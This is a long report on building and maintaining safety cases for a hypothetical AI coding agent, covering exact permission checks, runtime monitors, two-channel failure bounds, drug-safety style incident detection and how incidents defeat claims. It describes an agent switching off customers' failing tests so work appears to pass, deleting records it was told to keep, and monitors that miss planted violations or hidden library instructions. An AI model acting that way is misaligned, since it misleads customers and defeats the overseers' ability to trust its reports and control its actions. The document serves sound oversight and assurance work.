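If one of the front truck's two speed measurements fails, its speed can be guaranteed only to within 4 km/h, and the rear truck drops back. At 80 km/h, by the paper's formula, the extra uncertainty adds about 1.2 metres to the safe distance if the front truck can brake at 1 g. If the remaining conditions fail too, the trucks stop driving as a pair. Always assuming the worst delay and the worst speed error would also be safe, but it would lose most of the fuel saving.

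A certificate for the coding agent might let it change files while the permission check and the monitor are both running and the latest backup is less than an hour old. If the monitor stopped responding, the agent could only read files. Asking the customer to approve each command would be a poor fallback, because Anthropic's paid testers rejected so few dangerous commands.

### Demands on the check itself

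Reich and colleagues require a runtime monitor to meet the standard required for the hazard it guards against. *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification*, by NASA's Alwyn Goodloe, lists in more detail what a developer must show before a monitor can protect a system that can't be assured any other way. If the monitor guarantees safety, it must be at least as reliable as the whole system has to be. It must also keep working when the system it watches fails. For the coding agent, this means running the permission check outside the agent's environment, so that the agent can't edit the check or exhaust its memory.

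The specification has to come from the safety analysis, and experts have to confirm it. People want a driverless car not to hit pedestrians, but a monitor needs a rule like "stay five metres from any object in the vehicle's path", which may not be what the expert meant. The data also have to be available. Goodloe found that this apparently minor requirement often caused delays and sometimes stopped a project.

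The monitor's code needs checking too. Goodloe's group builds monitors with a NASA tool called Copilot, which is unrelated to the coding assistant. Random tests uncovered several bugs during Copilot's early development, and an analysis program later found a division by zero in a monitor's code. Even a correct monitor must act in time without disturbing the system it protects. If several monitors raise alarms at once, their responses must not conflict. An attacker may also set off an alarm, for example to make a coding agent shut down during urgent work.

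Goodloe considers the response one of the hardest problems. In some fields, designing a safe way to take over may be as difficult as designing the autonomous system. A coding agent has an advantage because it can usually stop safely, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying.

### The two-channel bound

A safety case for the coding agent has to combine a failure rate for the agent with a proof about the check. Littlewood and Rushby derive a simple rule for doing so. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems, or channels, that can each shut down the reactor. The primary channel contains about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary channel is hard-wired and so simple that its engineers might plausibly claim it has no design faults.

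In a system with a main channel (A) and a simple checker (B), B is "perfect" if it would never fail critically, however long it ran. Perfection is different from reliability. A checker that is 99.9 per cent reliable fails once in 1,000 demands, whereas a 99.9 per cent probability of perfection means that, of 1,000 checkers built in a similar way, one would be expected ever to fail.

The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand. A perfect B never fails, so every system failure requires an imperfect B:

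P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

The two sides would be equal if an imperfect B failed every time A did, so the rule gives no credit for the failures that an imperfect checker would still catch. Whether B contains a fault is settled once engineers have built it. Learning that it does contain one says nothing about whether A will fail on the next demand, so the two probabilities multiply:

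P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1 per cent probability of being imperfect, the bound is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

This figure is an average over two possibilities. There is a 99 per cent chance that the checker is perfect and the system never fails in this way, and a 1 per cent chance that the checker is imperfect and the system may fail as often as once in 1,000 demands. An assessor can therefore be 99 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, but if that is wrong, the rate may be 100 times higher. The operating record can help to rule out the second possibility. About 3,000 sessions without such a failure would rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence, as long as something other than the check, such as the file server's log, records what the agent did. A rarer fault in the checker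 would take longer to detect.

The multiplication also assumes that the assessor knows both probabilities. In practice, an assessor who sees A fail may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements, and so trust B less. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues examine this remaining dependence between beliefs about A and B in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*. Littlewood and Rushby add an allowance for faults common to both channels. They suggest 1 in 100,000, a limit that British nuclear assessors use. Adding it doubles the result in the example to about 2 in 100,000.

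Another solution is to multiply the two claimed bounds and add the doubts about each. Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent confident that A fails less than once in 1,000 demands, and 90 per cent confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 1 per cent. The doubts of 5 and 10 per cent add up to 15 per cent, so the assessor can be at least 85 per cent confident that the product of the two probabilities is below 1 in 100,000.

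The coding agent differs slightly from a reactor, because the agent does all the work and the check can only refuse. For this arrangement, Littlewood and Rushby give the bound

failure rate ≤ M + F × P

where F is the main channel's failure rate, P is the probability that the checker is imperfect and M is the rate of failures from anything the two share. They expect good design to make M small. If the developer had to assume an M of 1 in 100,000 sessions, it would use up the coding agent's entire allowance. The check should therefore find out for itself which file a command would change, without relying on the agent's description.

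### Why a learned classifier doesn't qualify

If the developer replaced the permission check with a classifier, a model trained to recognise dangerous commands, the bound would equal the agent's own failure rate. The coding agent's monitor missed 80 of 200 planted violations, so it is certainly imperfect and P is 1. P would also be 1 for a classifier that caught 199 of 200. A classifier can still make the agent much safer, but the developer has to support that claim with a measured detection rate.

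Multiplying the error rates of two fallible components can also underestimate how often both fail, because they tend to fail on the same difficult cases. Suppose 1 per cent of sessions are difficult, and the agent and the classifier each fail in 10 per cent of those and in no others. Each then fails in 1 session in 1,000 overall, and multiplying the two rates gives 1 in a million. But if their errors are independent within the difficult sessions, both fail in 1 per cent of those sessions, or 1 in 10,000 overall, which is a hundred times as often. The joint failure rate could be higher still if their errors are correlated within those sessions. For example, a hidden instruction in a code library that causes the agent to misclassify a deletion as routine may well have the same effect on a classifier built from a similar model.

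An engineer interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* recommended using separate AI systems to generate code and its guardrails, just as companies separate developers from testers. This probably reduces shared errors, but leading models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) goes further, with an example in which a sensor uses machine learning but the guards that check for unsafe behaviour do not, because machine learning might make the guards impossible to verify. This is the right rule for any check meant to count under the two-channel bound.

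A small permission check can support a claim of perfection because its task has an exact description. Engineers can prove that the code matches the description, or generate the code from it automatically. Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for such software, though they admit that nobody has experience in assigning them. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) examines how formal verification can go wrong, which an assessor has to consider when choosing the probability. For instance, a proof might overlook a link inside the project folder that points to a file outside it. If the check allows even one write that it should have refused, the claim of perfection is false and the developer has to replace the check.

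### Exact checks for the coding agent

A property can be checked exactly if a program can decide, from data it can reliably obtain, whether the next command would violate it. Many of the coding agent's limits meet this condition, but the requirement to do what the customer wanted does not.

| Property | Exact check | What the safety case can say |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes only in the project folder | Compare each file's real location with the folder | No writes elsewhere, if every write passes through a perfect check |
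| The agent contacts only the test server | Compare each network address with a list | No direct contact with other machines; nothing about what the test server passes on |
| A backup precedes every migration | Refuse the migration until a backup has finished and a test restore has worked | The customer can recover the data; nothing about whether the migration was wanted |
| The agent uses only the passwords it was given | Send all log-ins through a gateway that accepts only those passwords | No other log-ins through the gateway; nothing about passwords copied into a file |
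| The agent deletes only files the customer wants deleted | None | A measured failure rate, corrected for the detection rate |

Invented rates can illustrate how these statements combine. Suppose the agent would attempt a serious unauthorised action outside its limits in 1 session in 1,000, and one inside the project folder in 1 session in 50,000. If there is a 1 per cent probability that the permission check is imperfect, the bound for actions outside the limits is 1 in 100,000, which already uses the whole allowance. A more thorough proof that reduced this probability to 0.1 per cent would lower the bound to 1 in 1,000,000.

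The permission check has no effect on actions inside the folder, which happen in 2 sessions in 100,000. If the monitor blocks 60 per cent of them, 0.8 in 100,000 remain. This brings the total to 0.9 in 100,000, which is just within the claim but leaves almost no margin for faults that the agent and the check share. Nearly 90 per cent of the remaining risk comes from actions that no exact check covers, so further work on the permission check would achieve little.

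It may be easier for the developer to change the system so that an exact check covers more of the harm than to improve the monitor. For example, a program can't decide whether a customer wanted a file deleted, but it can keep every deleted file recoverable for 30 days in storage that the agent can't reach. Most mistaken deletions inside the folder would then do little lasting damage, and the safety case would no longer depend on the monitor to recognise them.

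## Finding harms that nobody specified: methods from drug safety

Permission checks, monitors and planted violations all cover failures the developer has already described. Suppose the coding agent sometimes does something nobody anticipated. When a customer's software fails its tests (small programs that check whether the software works), the agent switches them off, so the software seems to pass. It does this without leaving the project folder or deleting anything, so neither the permission check nor the monitor flags it. The developer will probably find out only when a customer complains.

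Complaints matter even where automatic monitoring is extensive. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of cloud services that run generative AI, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Drug regulators have spent decades finding unexpected harms in reports of this kind, in a field called pharmacovigilance.

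### Why approval is not enough for medicines

In 1938, after a medicine sold without safety testing killed more than 100 people, the United States began requiring manufacturers to provide evidence of a drug's safety before selling it. Since 1962 they have also had to report adverse reactions, as Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) recount in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*.

Trials before approval are too small to find rare reactions. They generally have no more than 3,000 participants, according to *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024). By the 3/n rule, a reaction that none of 3,000 people had could still affect 1 in 1,000. Trials also tend to leave out the youngest and oldest patients and those with other illnesses. About 4 per cent of new drugs leave the market because of serious harms that the trials missed, according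 to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*.

### From a report to a decision

Drug safety work moves through five steps.

1. **Individual reports.** A patient, doctor or manufacturer describes a suspected reaction, including the dose, the dates and any other medicines the patient was taking. A shared dictionary of medical terms, MedDRA, lets analysts count the same reaction under the same name.
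2. **Signal detection.** Analysts search the reports for a signal, a pattern which suggests that a harm may be linked to a product and calls for investigation. A signal doesn't prove the link.
3. **Assessment of cause.** Reviewers return to the individual cases. If a reaction stopped when the patient came off the drug and returned when they took it again, the drug probably caused it. Reviewers grade each case from "certain" to "unlikely", or mark it as impossible to assess.
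4. **Confirmatory study.** Researchers compare people who took the drug with similar people who didn't.
5. **Action.** The regulator or manufacturer adds a warning, restricts the drug or withdraws it.

Balendran and colleagues propose counterparts to drug safety methods for AI in healthcare, most of which would also suit a coding agent. A report should give the system's version, the other software involved and the events that led to the error. To find the cause, the developer tries to reproduce the error and then removes one component at a time. For example, if an agent has been switching off tests and stops when the developer removes a customer's file of standing instructions, that file is part of the cause.

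### Calculating a reporting ratio

A common tool for the second step is the proportional reporting ratio. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) developed it in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, using the British database of suspected drug reactions. It compares the share of a product's reports that name a given harm with the same share for other products. Suppose a shared database of complaints about coding agents contains these reports:

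| | Reports of tests switched off | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's agent | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other agents | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 |

The ratio is

(20 / 1,000) / (100 / 20,000) = 2% / 0.5% = 4

If complaints about the developer's agent had the same mix as complaints about the other agents, only 5 of the 1,000 would have named this harm.

Evans and colleagues required at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, and a value of 4 corresponds roughly to the usual 5 per cent level of significance. The example has a value of about 35 and easily meets all three criteria. A newer product could meet them with only three such complaints among its first 100, which would give a ratio of 6 and a chi-squared value of nearly 8.

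With such a low threshold, most signals are not new harms. Evans and colleagues applied the criteria to 15 recently marketed drugs and found 481 signals. Of these, 70 per cent were already known reactions, 13 per cent probably came from the patients' underlying disease, and 17 per cent, about 80 signals, needed further evaluation.

Analysts who screen thousands of combinations of products and harms also find some signals by chance. A thousand independent comparisons at the 5 per cent level would produce about 50 false signals. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a 2026 study of antibiotics in Japan, therefore keeps the three criteria and adds a correction for multiple comparisons.

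### Why the ratio is not a rate of harm

The calculation does not account for how much each product was used. Suppose the developer's agent ran 10 million sessions while the others ran 20 million. The database would then contain 2 reports of switched-off tests per million sessions for the developer's agent and 5 per million for the others. The developer's agent has the lower rate of reported harm, even though its reporting ratio is 4. The ratio is high because its customers report so few other problems.

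The ratio can also hide a harm. If a price rise brought in 3,000 more complaints about the developer's agent, the 20 reports would be 0.5 per cent of 4,000 reports and the ratio would fall to 1, even though the agent was switching off tests as often as before.

Drug databases have the same limitation. They contain reports only about people who took some drug, so there is no untreated group for comparison. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) concludes that such data can show an association between a drug and a harm but can't establish that the drug caused the harm.

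### Under-reporting and publicity

Most adverse drug reactions are never reported to a database. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had counted reactions independently. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94 per cent, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82 to 98 per cent. In studies of particular serious reactions, the median was still 85 per cent. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4 per cent of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, had been reported to the national programme.

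Multiplying the number of reports by a standard factor won't correct for under-reporting, because the rate of under-reporting varies too widely. Twenty reports would represent about 110 harms if 82 per cent went unreported, and 1,000 if 98 per cent did. Under-reporting leaves the reporting ratio unchanged if it affects all harms from a given product equally, which is a good reason to use the ratio for screening. But an absence of reports is weak evidence that harms are rare. If customers report 6 per cent of serious unauthorised actions, 300,000 sessions without a complaint support an upper limit of only 1 such action in 6,000 sessions.

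Publicity changes the share of harms that people report. Suppose only 5 of 1,000 complaints about the developer's agent mention switched-off tests, giving that harm a ratio of 1. A news story then makes customers four times as likely to report it. The count rises to 20 and the ratio to almost 4, although the agent hasn't changed.

This happened with rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx. *Reverse translation of adverse event reports* found that the number of reports from doctors stayed level between the publication of a worrying trial and the addition of a label warning, while the number from lawyers grew substantially. An analyst should therefore look at who submitted the reports and when, as well as how many there are.

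### A rare harm and a common one

RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, went on sale in the United States in August 1998. In trials before approval, 5 of 10,054 infants who received a rotavirus vaccine and 1 of 4,633 in the comparison group had developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the bowel folds into another. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the label mentioned the risk and regulators watched for it.

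By July 1999, the national database of vaccine reactions contained 15 cases of intussusception after rotavirus vaccination. The manufacturer estimated that infants had received about 1.5 million doses. In *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used that figure and the normal rate of the condition to calculate that 14 to 16 infants would have developed it within a week of a dose by chance alone. The database contained 11 such cases over the same period, fewer than expected by chance.

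CDC took the reports seriously for other reasons. Thirteen of the 15 infants had fallen ill after the first of three doses, and 12 of the 15 had fallen ill within a week of a dose. In the previous eight years, the database had received only four reports of the condition for all other vaccines combined. Early data from a Californian health insurer and from Minnesota also suggested a higher risk, but there was too little from either source to be conclusive. On 16 July, CDC recommended suspending the vaccine.

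Larger studies confirmed the link. CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (2004) describes a study that compared 429 infants who had the condition with 1,763 who didn't, and found that the risk was 37 times as high three to seven days after the first dose. A study of 463,277 children found that it was 30 times as high. By the end of 1999, the database contained 112 cases, most of them confirmed from medical records. The surge in reports after the suspension had made the count more complete, but comparing it with earlier counts for other vaccines would have exaggerated the risk. CDC estimated that about half of all cases had been reported, which is a high share for such systems. Doubling the original 11 to account for unreported cases gives 22, more than chance would explain.

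The decision to withdraw the vaccine also depended on its benefits. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* estimates that the vaccine caused one or two extra cases of intussusception per 10,000 vaccinated infants. Rotavirus killed 20 to 40 American children a year, and doctors believed that giving fluids by mouth could prevent most severe complications. Worldwide, it killed about 600,000 children a year, so the same risk might have been acceptable elsewhere.

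Rofecoxib did far more damage, and its harms were much harder to detect through reports. It was on sale from 1999 to 2004, and more than 80 million people took it. A trial found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* calculates that this rate would mean about 1.3 million extra heart attacks or strokes among everyone who took the drug. This estimate is rough because patients took the drug for different lengths of time.

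Heart attacks are common in people who have never taken the painkiller rofecoxib, so a doctor whose elderly patient had one while taking it had little reason to suspect the drug. In a controlled trial in 2000, 0.5 per cent of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 per cent of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Even then the cause was in doubt, and *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that the difference was first attributed to naproxen protecting the heart. The manufacturer withdrew rofecoxib in 2004, after a trial that compared it with a placebo.

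Heart attacks eventually appeared in reports to the American database about 18 times as often as expected, according to *Reverse translation of adverse event reports*. But that figure includes the lawyers' reports, so it doesn't show that the database could have given an early warning.

The difference between the two cases comes from the background rate. If a harm normally affects 1 person in 100,000 and a product adds 1 in 10,000, the rate rises elevenfold. If the normal rate is 1 in 100 and the product adds 1 in 1,000, the product harms ten times as many people as in the first case, but the rate rises by only a tenth. For the coding agent, a deleted production database is the first kind of harm, because customers rarely lose one and will complain when they do. A small increase in security flaws is the second kind, because programmers also write flawed code without the agent, so a customer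 who finds a flaw is unlikely to blame the agent.

### Searching the records directly

To find a common harm, analysts have to search records that exist whether or not anyone suspects a problem, which is called active surveillance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this with health insurance claims through its Sentinel Initiative. The claims list prescriptions and hospital stays, so analysts can calculate the rate of harm among people who took a drug and compare it with the rate among people who didn't.

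Even cruder records would have been informative about rofecoxib. *The Tell-Tale Heart* found that hospital stays for heart attacks rose by 18.5 per cent while the drug was on sale and closely followed prescriptions for it and a similar drug. Stays for appendicitis, pneumonia and one other condition showed no such pattern. This suggests a link, but doesn't show that the patients who had heart attacks were taking the drug. Insurance claims can show whether the same person took the drug and had a heart attack, although people who take a drug may still differ in other ways from those who don't.

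The coding agent's session logs can serve the same purpose as insurance claims. The developer could compare how often security flaws appear in the agent's code and in code that the same customers' programmers wrote for similar tasks. This method requires a comparison group, which may not exist for harms that develop over years and reach nearly everyone.

### Testing while the data arrive

Checking active surveillance figures every week with an ordinary statistical test would produce too many false alarms. Sequential tests account for the repeated checking. Gailmard and colleagues cite evidence from the Vaccine Safety Datalink, an American vaccine monitoring system, that continuous sequential analysis improves the speed and power of signal detection.

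The classic version is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised during the Second World War. The developer chooses two failure rates and updates a score that shows which of them explains the record better. For the coding agent, let the rates be 1 and 3 serious unauthorised actions per 100,000 sessions. After n sessions with k failures, the score is very nearly

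k × ln 3 − n × 0.00002

A failure is three times as likely at the higher rate, so each one adds ln 3, or about 1.10. Each session subtracts 0.00002, the difference between the two rates.

The developer must also choose two error rates. Suppose it accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if the true rate is the lower one, and a 10 per cent chance of missing the problem if the true rate is the higher one. Wald's limits are then

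- alarm at ln(0.90 / 0.05) = 2.89
- stop in favour of the lower rate at ln(0.10 / 0.95) = −2.25

The test continues while the score is between the limits. Three failures within 10,000 sessions give a score of 3.30 − 0.20 = 3.10, which raises an alarm. With no failures, the score reaches the lower limit of −2.25 after about 112,600 sessions, which is less than six days' use.

| Failures so far | Alarm if they occur within | Lower rate favoured after |
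|---|---|---|
| 0 | no alarm possible | 112,600 sessions |
| 1 | no alarm possible | 167,500 sessions |
| 2 | no alarm possible | 222,400 sessions |
| 3 | 20,300 sessions | 277,400 sessions |
| 4 | 75,200 sessions | 332,300 sessions |

A fixed-length test with the same error rates would need about 392,000 sessions. The sequential test needs roughly 200,000 on average, whichever of the two rates is true.

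The developer still needs 300,000 clean sessions to support its claim. The 112,600 clean sessions in this test favour a rate of 1 in 100,000 over a rate of 3, but are only weak evidence against a rate of 2. By the 3/n rule, they support an upper limit of about 2.7 in 100,000. The test is good at detecting a large deterioration, but passing it is weak evidence that the agent meets its limit.

If the monitor catches 60 per cent of failures, both rates in the calculation fall to 60 per cent of their original values, and the test needs about 188,000 clean sessions to favour the lower one. If the developer starts a new test whenever the last one ends, the test's error rates apply to each round separately. With about 30 rounds in a year, even an agent at the lower rate would probably set off at least one false alarm. The developer can set a stricter alarm limit or use a variant of the test designed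 for continuous monitoring over a fixed period.

Sequential testing also works only for a harm that somebody has defined. Nobody could have used it to monitor switched-off tests before the first complaints, so the developer needs reports to find the harm and sequential testing to track it afterwards.

### What AI developers can do that drug regulators can't

Once a customer reports a harm, the developer can search its old logs for it. Suppose 8 customers complain about switched-off tests, and a search of 450,000 logged sessions finds 90 where this happened. The rate is then 1 in 5,000 sessions, and 91 per cent of cases went unreported. A drug regulator would need a separate study to find either figure.

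At the third step, the developer has an advantage over a doctor, who can rarely justify giving a patient a drug again after a serious reaction. The developer can replay a session without risk to the customer, changing one thing at a time. Replay works well for harm to files but less well for harm to people. For example, it can show that a chatbot advises a user to stop taking medication, but not whether the user stopped.

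AI companies can also act quickly. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) describe an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made it flatter users, endorse conspiracy theories and encourage some people to stop their medication. OpenAI's checks hadn't identified the problem, but users complained on social media, and the company reversed the update about a week later.

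That success depended on the problem being widespread and often funny. Dai and colleagues point out that a failure could go unnoticed if it affects a small group and doesn't make a good social media post. They propose that developers, business customers or outside bodies collect reports about one system and combine them over time. For example, a hospital could do this for software that writes doctors' notes. They knew of no mainstream AI product with such a reporting process.

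### What is missing for AI

A tablet sold today contains the same drug as one sold ten years ago, but an AI developer may change its product every week, so reports from different versions describe different products. At 20,000 sessions a day, the coding agent runs 140,000 sessions a week, so many of Wald's tests would still be running when the next version arrived.

AI incident reporting also has no counterpart to MedDRA. Sidhu and colleagues found that official and independent definitions differ on whether an event that could have caused harm, but didn't, counts as an incident. Nobody has settled whether a failure that recurs in a thousand sessions is one incident or a thousand. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, hosts several classification schemes, but none has been applied to all its entries. Such differences alone can change a reporting ratio. If half of the other agents'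 reports of switched-off tests were filed under "deception" instead, the ratio in the example would double to 8.

The third gap is exposure. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that readers can't judge the size of a risk from reports without usage figures, which AI companies mostly keep to themselves. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, list figures that governments could request, including total use, use by industry and region, the purpose of requests and the tools a system can access. They want governments to link these figures to incident reports. Companies may object that the figures would reveal gaps in the market to competitors. Stein and colleagues suggest following Britain's statistics office, which receives aggregated data from payment companies. With usage totals alone, analysts could replace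 the reporting ratio in the example with a comparison of reported harms per session.

### Getting people to report

Gailmard and colleagues compared 11 American reporting systems and recommend that AI reporting start small, with developers required to report only a narrow set of severe events. Users and other firms could report anything else voluntarily. They also favour legal protection for people who report honestly. Many of the 11 systems already offer some protection, such as aviation's confidential system, which spares pilots certain penalties if they file a report.

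In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied nine industries and found that few incident reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because people report less when a report may lead to a fine. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes. The learning system is likely to be more informative for a safety case, since a developer that faces penalties for each report has a reason to define incidents narrowly.

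Reporting systems can capture most incidents. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the American aviation regulator. At least ten other reporting systems supplement the main one, and air traffic staff supply 7 per cent of the reports. But a bird strike is hard to overlook and nobody has much reason to hide it, whereas a customer may never notice that the agent has switched off a test. More reporting channels won't help with that, so the developer should also show customers a list of every test the agent changed.

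Balendran and colleagues want each medical AI system to come with a list of known harms and their frequencies, as medicines do. On a drug label, "very rare" means fewer than 1 patient in 10,000. The coding agent's limit of 1 in 100,000 applies to each session, not each customer. At that limit, a customer who runs 2,500 sessions a year would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of a serious unauthorised action during the year, which is "common" on the drug-label scale. A developer that uses these terms therefore has to convert its rates from sessions to customers.

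## Deciding what an incident or near miss does to the case

The coding agent deletes a folder of billing records in the ninth hour of an eleven-hour session, although the customer told it at the start to keep them. The customer has no backup. The monitor raises no alarm, so the developer learns of the deletion from a complaint and confirms it as a serious unauthorised action. The log for that month contains no other confirmed failure in 600,000 sessions. The developer must now decide whether its claim still holds, and for which sessions.

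### What a defeater attacks

*Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) sorts defeaters by the part of the argument they attack. Its example is the argument that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. If Harry has renounced his citizenship, the conclusion is false, so this fact is a rebutting defeater. If both his parents were foreigners who had not legally settled in Bermuda, being born there doesn't make him British. This is an undercutting defeater, because Harry may still be British for another reason but the argument no longer shows it. If he was actually born in London, the evidence is wrong, and this is an undermining defeater.

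| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example for the coding agent | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | 12 confirmed failures in 600,000 sessions, which an agent exactly at the limit would reach in only 2 per cent of such periods | Withdraw the claim until the agent is safer |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The record comes from professional programmers, and most new customers are hobbyists | Limit the claim to professionals or collect a new record |
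| Undermining | The evidence | The monitor never read commands inside containers | Recount, using only the sessions it could read |

An incident can weaken a safety case's evidence or reasoning even if it doesn't rebut the claim, so all three need checking. The deletion of the billing records doesn't rebut the claim, because the limit allows an average of six failures a month. But it undermines the month's monitoring record, because the monitor missed it and may have missed other failures like it. It may also undercut the inference from the average session to very long ones.

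### True, unsupported or false

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases, gives every claim one of three ratings: true, unsupported or false. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, set out how a defeater changes the rating:

- An open doubt makes the claim it points to unsupported, even if nobody has investigated it yet.
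- If an investigation confirms the doubt, the claim stays unsupported until the developer changes the argument or the system. The developer may also accept the doubt as a residual risk, if the risk is small enough.
- If an investigation refutes the doubt, the claim gets its old rating back.
- A claim becomes false only if evidence directly contradicts it, or if somebody establishes its exact negation.

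A false assumption doesn't make the claim it supports false. The developer argues that if the users, the agent's reach and the monitor are all as described, the failure rate is below the limit. If the monitor doesn't work, the developer has lost its reason for believing the claim, but the agent may still be safe. Inferring that it is unsafe would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

Rating the claim "unsupported" avoids this fallacy, but the developer still can't keep the claim just because nothing bad has happened yet. A safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe, so use should usually be restricted almost as much when a claim is unsupported as when it is false.

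These rules would be unworkable if a developer applied them strictly to a product in use. Thousands of customers complain, and because every complaint counts as a doubt, the claim would never stay rated true for a full day. Bloomfield and colleagues designed the rules for developing and reviewing a case, when people can resolve each doubt before moving on. After release, the developer has to decide which doubts to investigate first. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) suggests ranking doubts by how far each could lower confidence in the main claim, whether it threatens the logic of the argument, how likely it is to prove justified, and how much work it would take to resolve.

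A single confirmed doubt can substantially reduce confidence in a safety case's overall claim. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse and found that 95 per cent confidence in its overall claim required 99.3 per cent confidence in each of seven components. If an incident reduced confidence in one component to 90 per cent, overall confidence would fall to about 86 per cent.

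### From the event to a restated claim

For the deleted billing records, the developer might proceed as follows.

1. Contain the damage. The developer stops all sessions that have run for more than eight hours. It saves the logs, the files and the exact version of the agent before anyone changes them, and informs those it has to tell.

2. Find every claim the event touches. The deletion counts as one failure against the main claim. It also casts doubt on the monitor and on the assumption that customers read the commands they approve, because this customer had left the agent running overnight. The assumption about the agent's reach is unaffected, since the records were inside the project folder.

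3. Find the cause. Suppose the agent deletes the records in 13 of 20 full-length replays, but in none of 20 when the customer's instruction is repeated in the eighth hour. The agent probably loses track of early instructions. The monitor had the same weakness, because it read only the last hour of the session.

4. Search the logs for the same cause as well as the same damage. Suppose the month included 2,000 sessions of more than eight hours, and the search finds six others in which the agent broke an early instruction but the customer could restore the files.

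5. Restrict use to conditions in which the cause can't operate. An eight-hour limit on sessions would do for now.

6. Repair the system or the argument. Bloomfield and colleagues mention adding a runtime monitor that detects the dangerous condition and prevents its effects. Here, the developer could have the agent reread its instructions every hour and give the monitor the whole session.

7. Test the repair on the original incident, on variations of it, and on cases that the people making the repair haven't seen. Twenty clean replays would still be consistent with the agent deleting the records 14 per cent of the time, and 300 would reduce that to 1 per cent.

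8. Restate the claim and keep the resolved defeater in the safety case, with an explanation. Later reviewers are likely to have the same doubt.

The order matters most for searching the logs and restating the claim. A developer who restates the claim first assumes that the failure a customer happened to report is the only one.

### One failure in 600,000 sessions

With one failure in 600,000 sessions, the 95 per cent upper limit is 4.74/600,000, or about 0.8 in 100,000. The main claim is still supported, provided the monitoring catches nearly all failures. If it catches only 60 per cent of them, the limit is 1.3 in 100,000 and the claim is unsupported. The claim would also be unsupported if the search found a second serious failure.

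For the 2,000 very long sessions, the limit is 4.74/2,000, or about 1 in 420, so the claim fails for this group. It had no support there before the incident either, because even 2,000 incident-free sessions would have supported a limit of only 1 in 667. The overall average hid this, as it did with refuelling on the Nimrod.

The failure does not by itself show that long sessions are especially dangerous, because the developer chose that group after seeing the failure. If long sessions met the limit of 1 in 100,000, the chance of any failure in 2,000 of them would be about 2 per cent. But every failure belongs to some small group, such as customers in one city or sessions begun on a Sunday, and most of these groups have no bearing on the risk. The 2 per cent would be convincing only if the developer had singled out long sessions before the failure, or had separate evidence about the cause.

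Counting hours instead of sessions also weakens the pattern. If the long sessions average 12 hours and the others 10 minutes, the long ones make up 19 per cent of the agent's working time, so a single failure would have a 19 per cent chance of occurring in a long session if every hour carried the same risk. The replays are much better evidence, because the agent kept the records whenever it had received the instruction recently.

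The main claim also depends on long sessions remaining rare. Suppose 1 in 2,000 long sessions fails and shorter sessions never do. The agent would reach six failures a month if 12,000 sessions that month, or 2 per cent of the total, were long. Customers tend to give an agent longer tasks as they come to trust it, so the developer should make the share of long sessions a safety performance indicator, with a threshold well below 2 per cent.

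The restated claim could cover only sessions of up to eight hours. There were 598,000 such sessions, none with a failure, which gives a limit of about 1 in 200,000. This figure is legitimate only if the developer prevents longer sessions. Otherwise, any developer could obtain a perfect record by excluding the group in which each failure occurred.

Supporting the original claim for long sessions would take 300,000 clean sessions, or more than 12 years at 2,000 a month. Supporting a claim of 1 in 1,000 would take six weeks. If customers need a stronger claim than that, the developer has to change the system, for example by keeping deleted files recoverable, instead of waiting for more data.

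### OpenAI's long-running model

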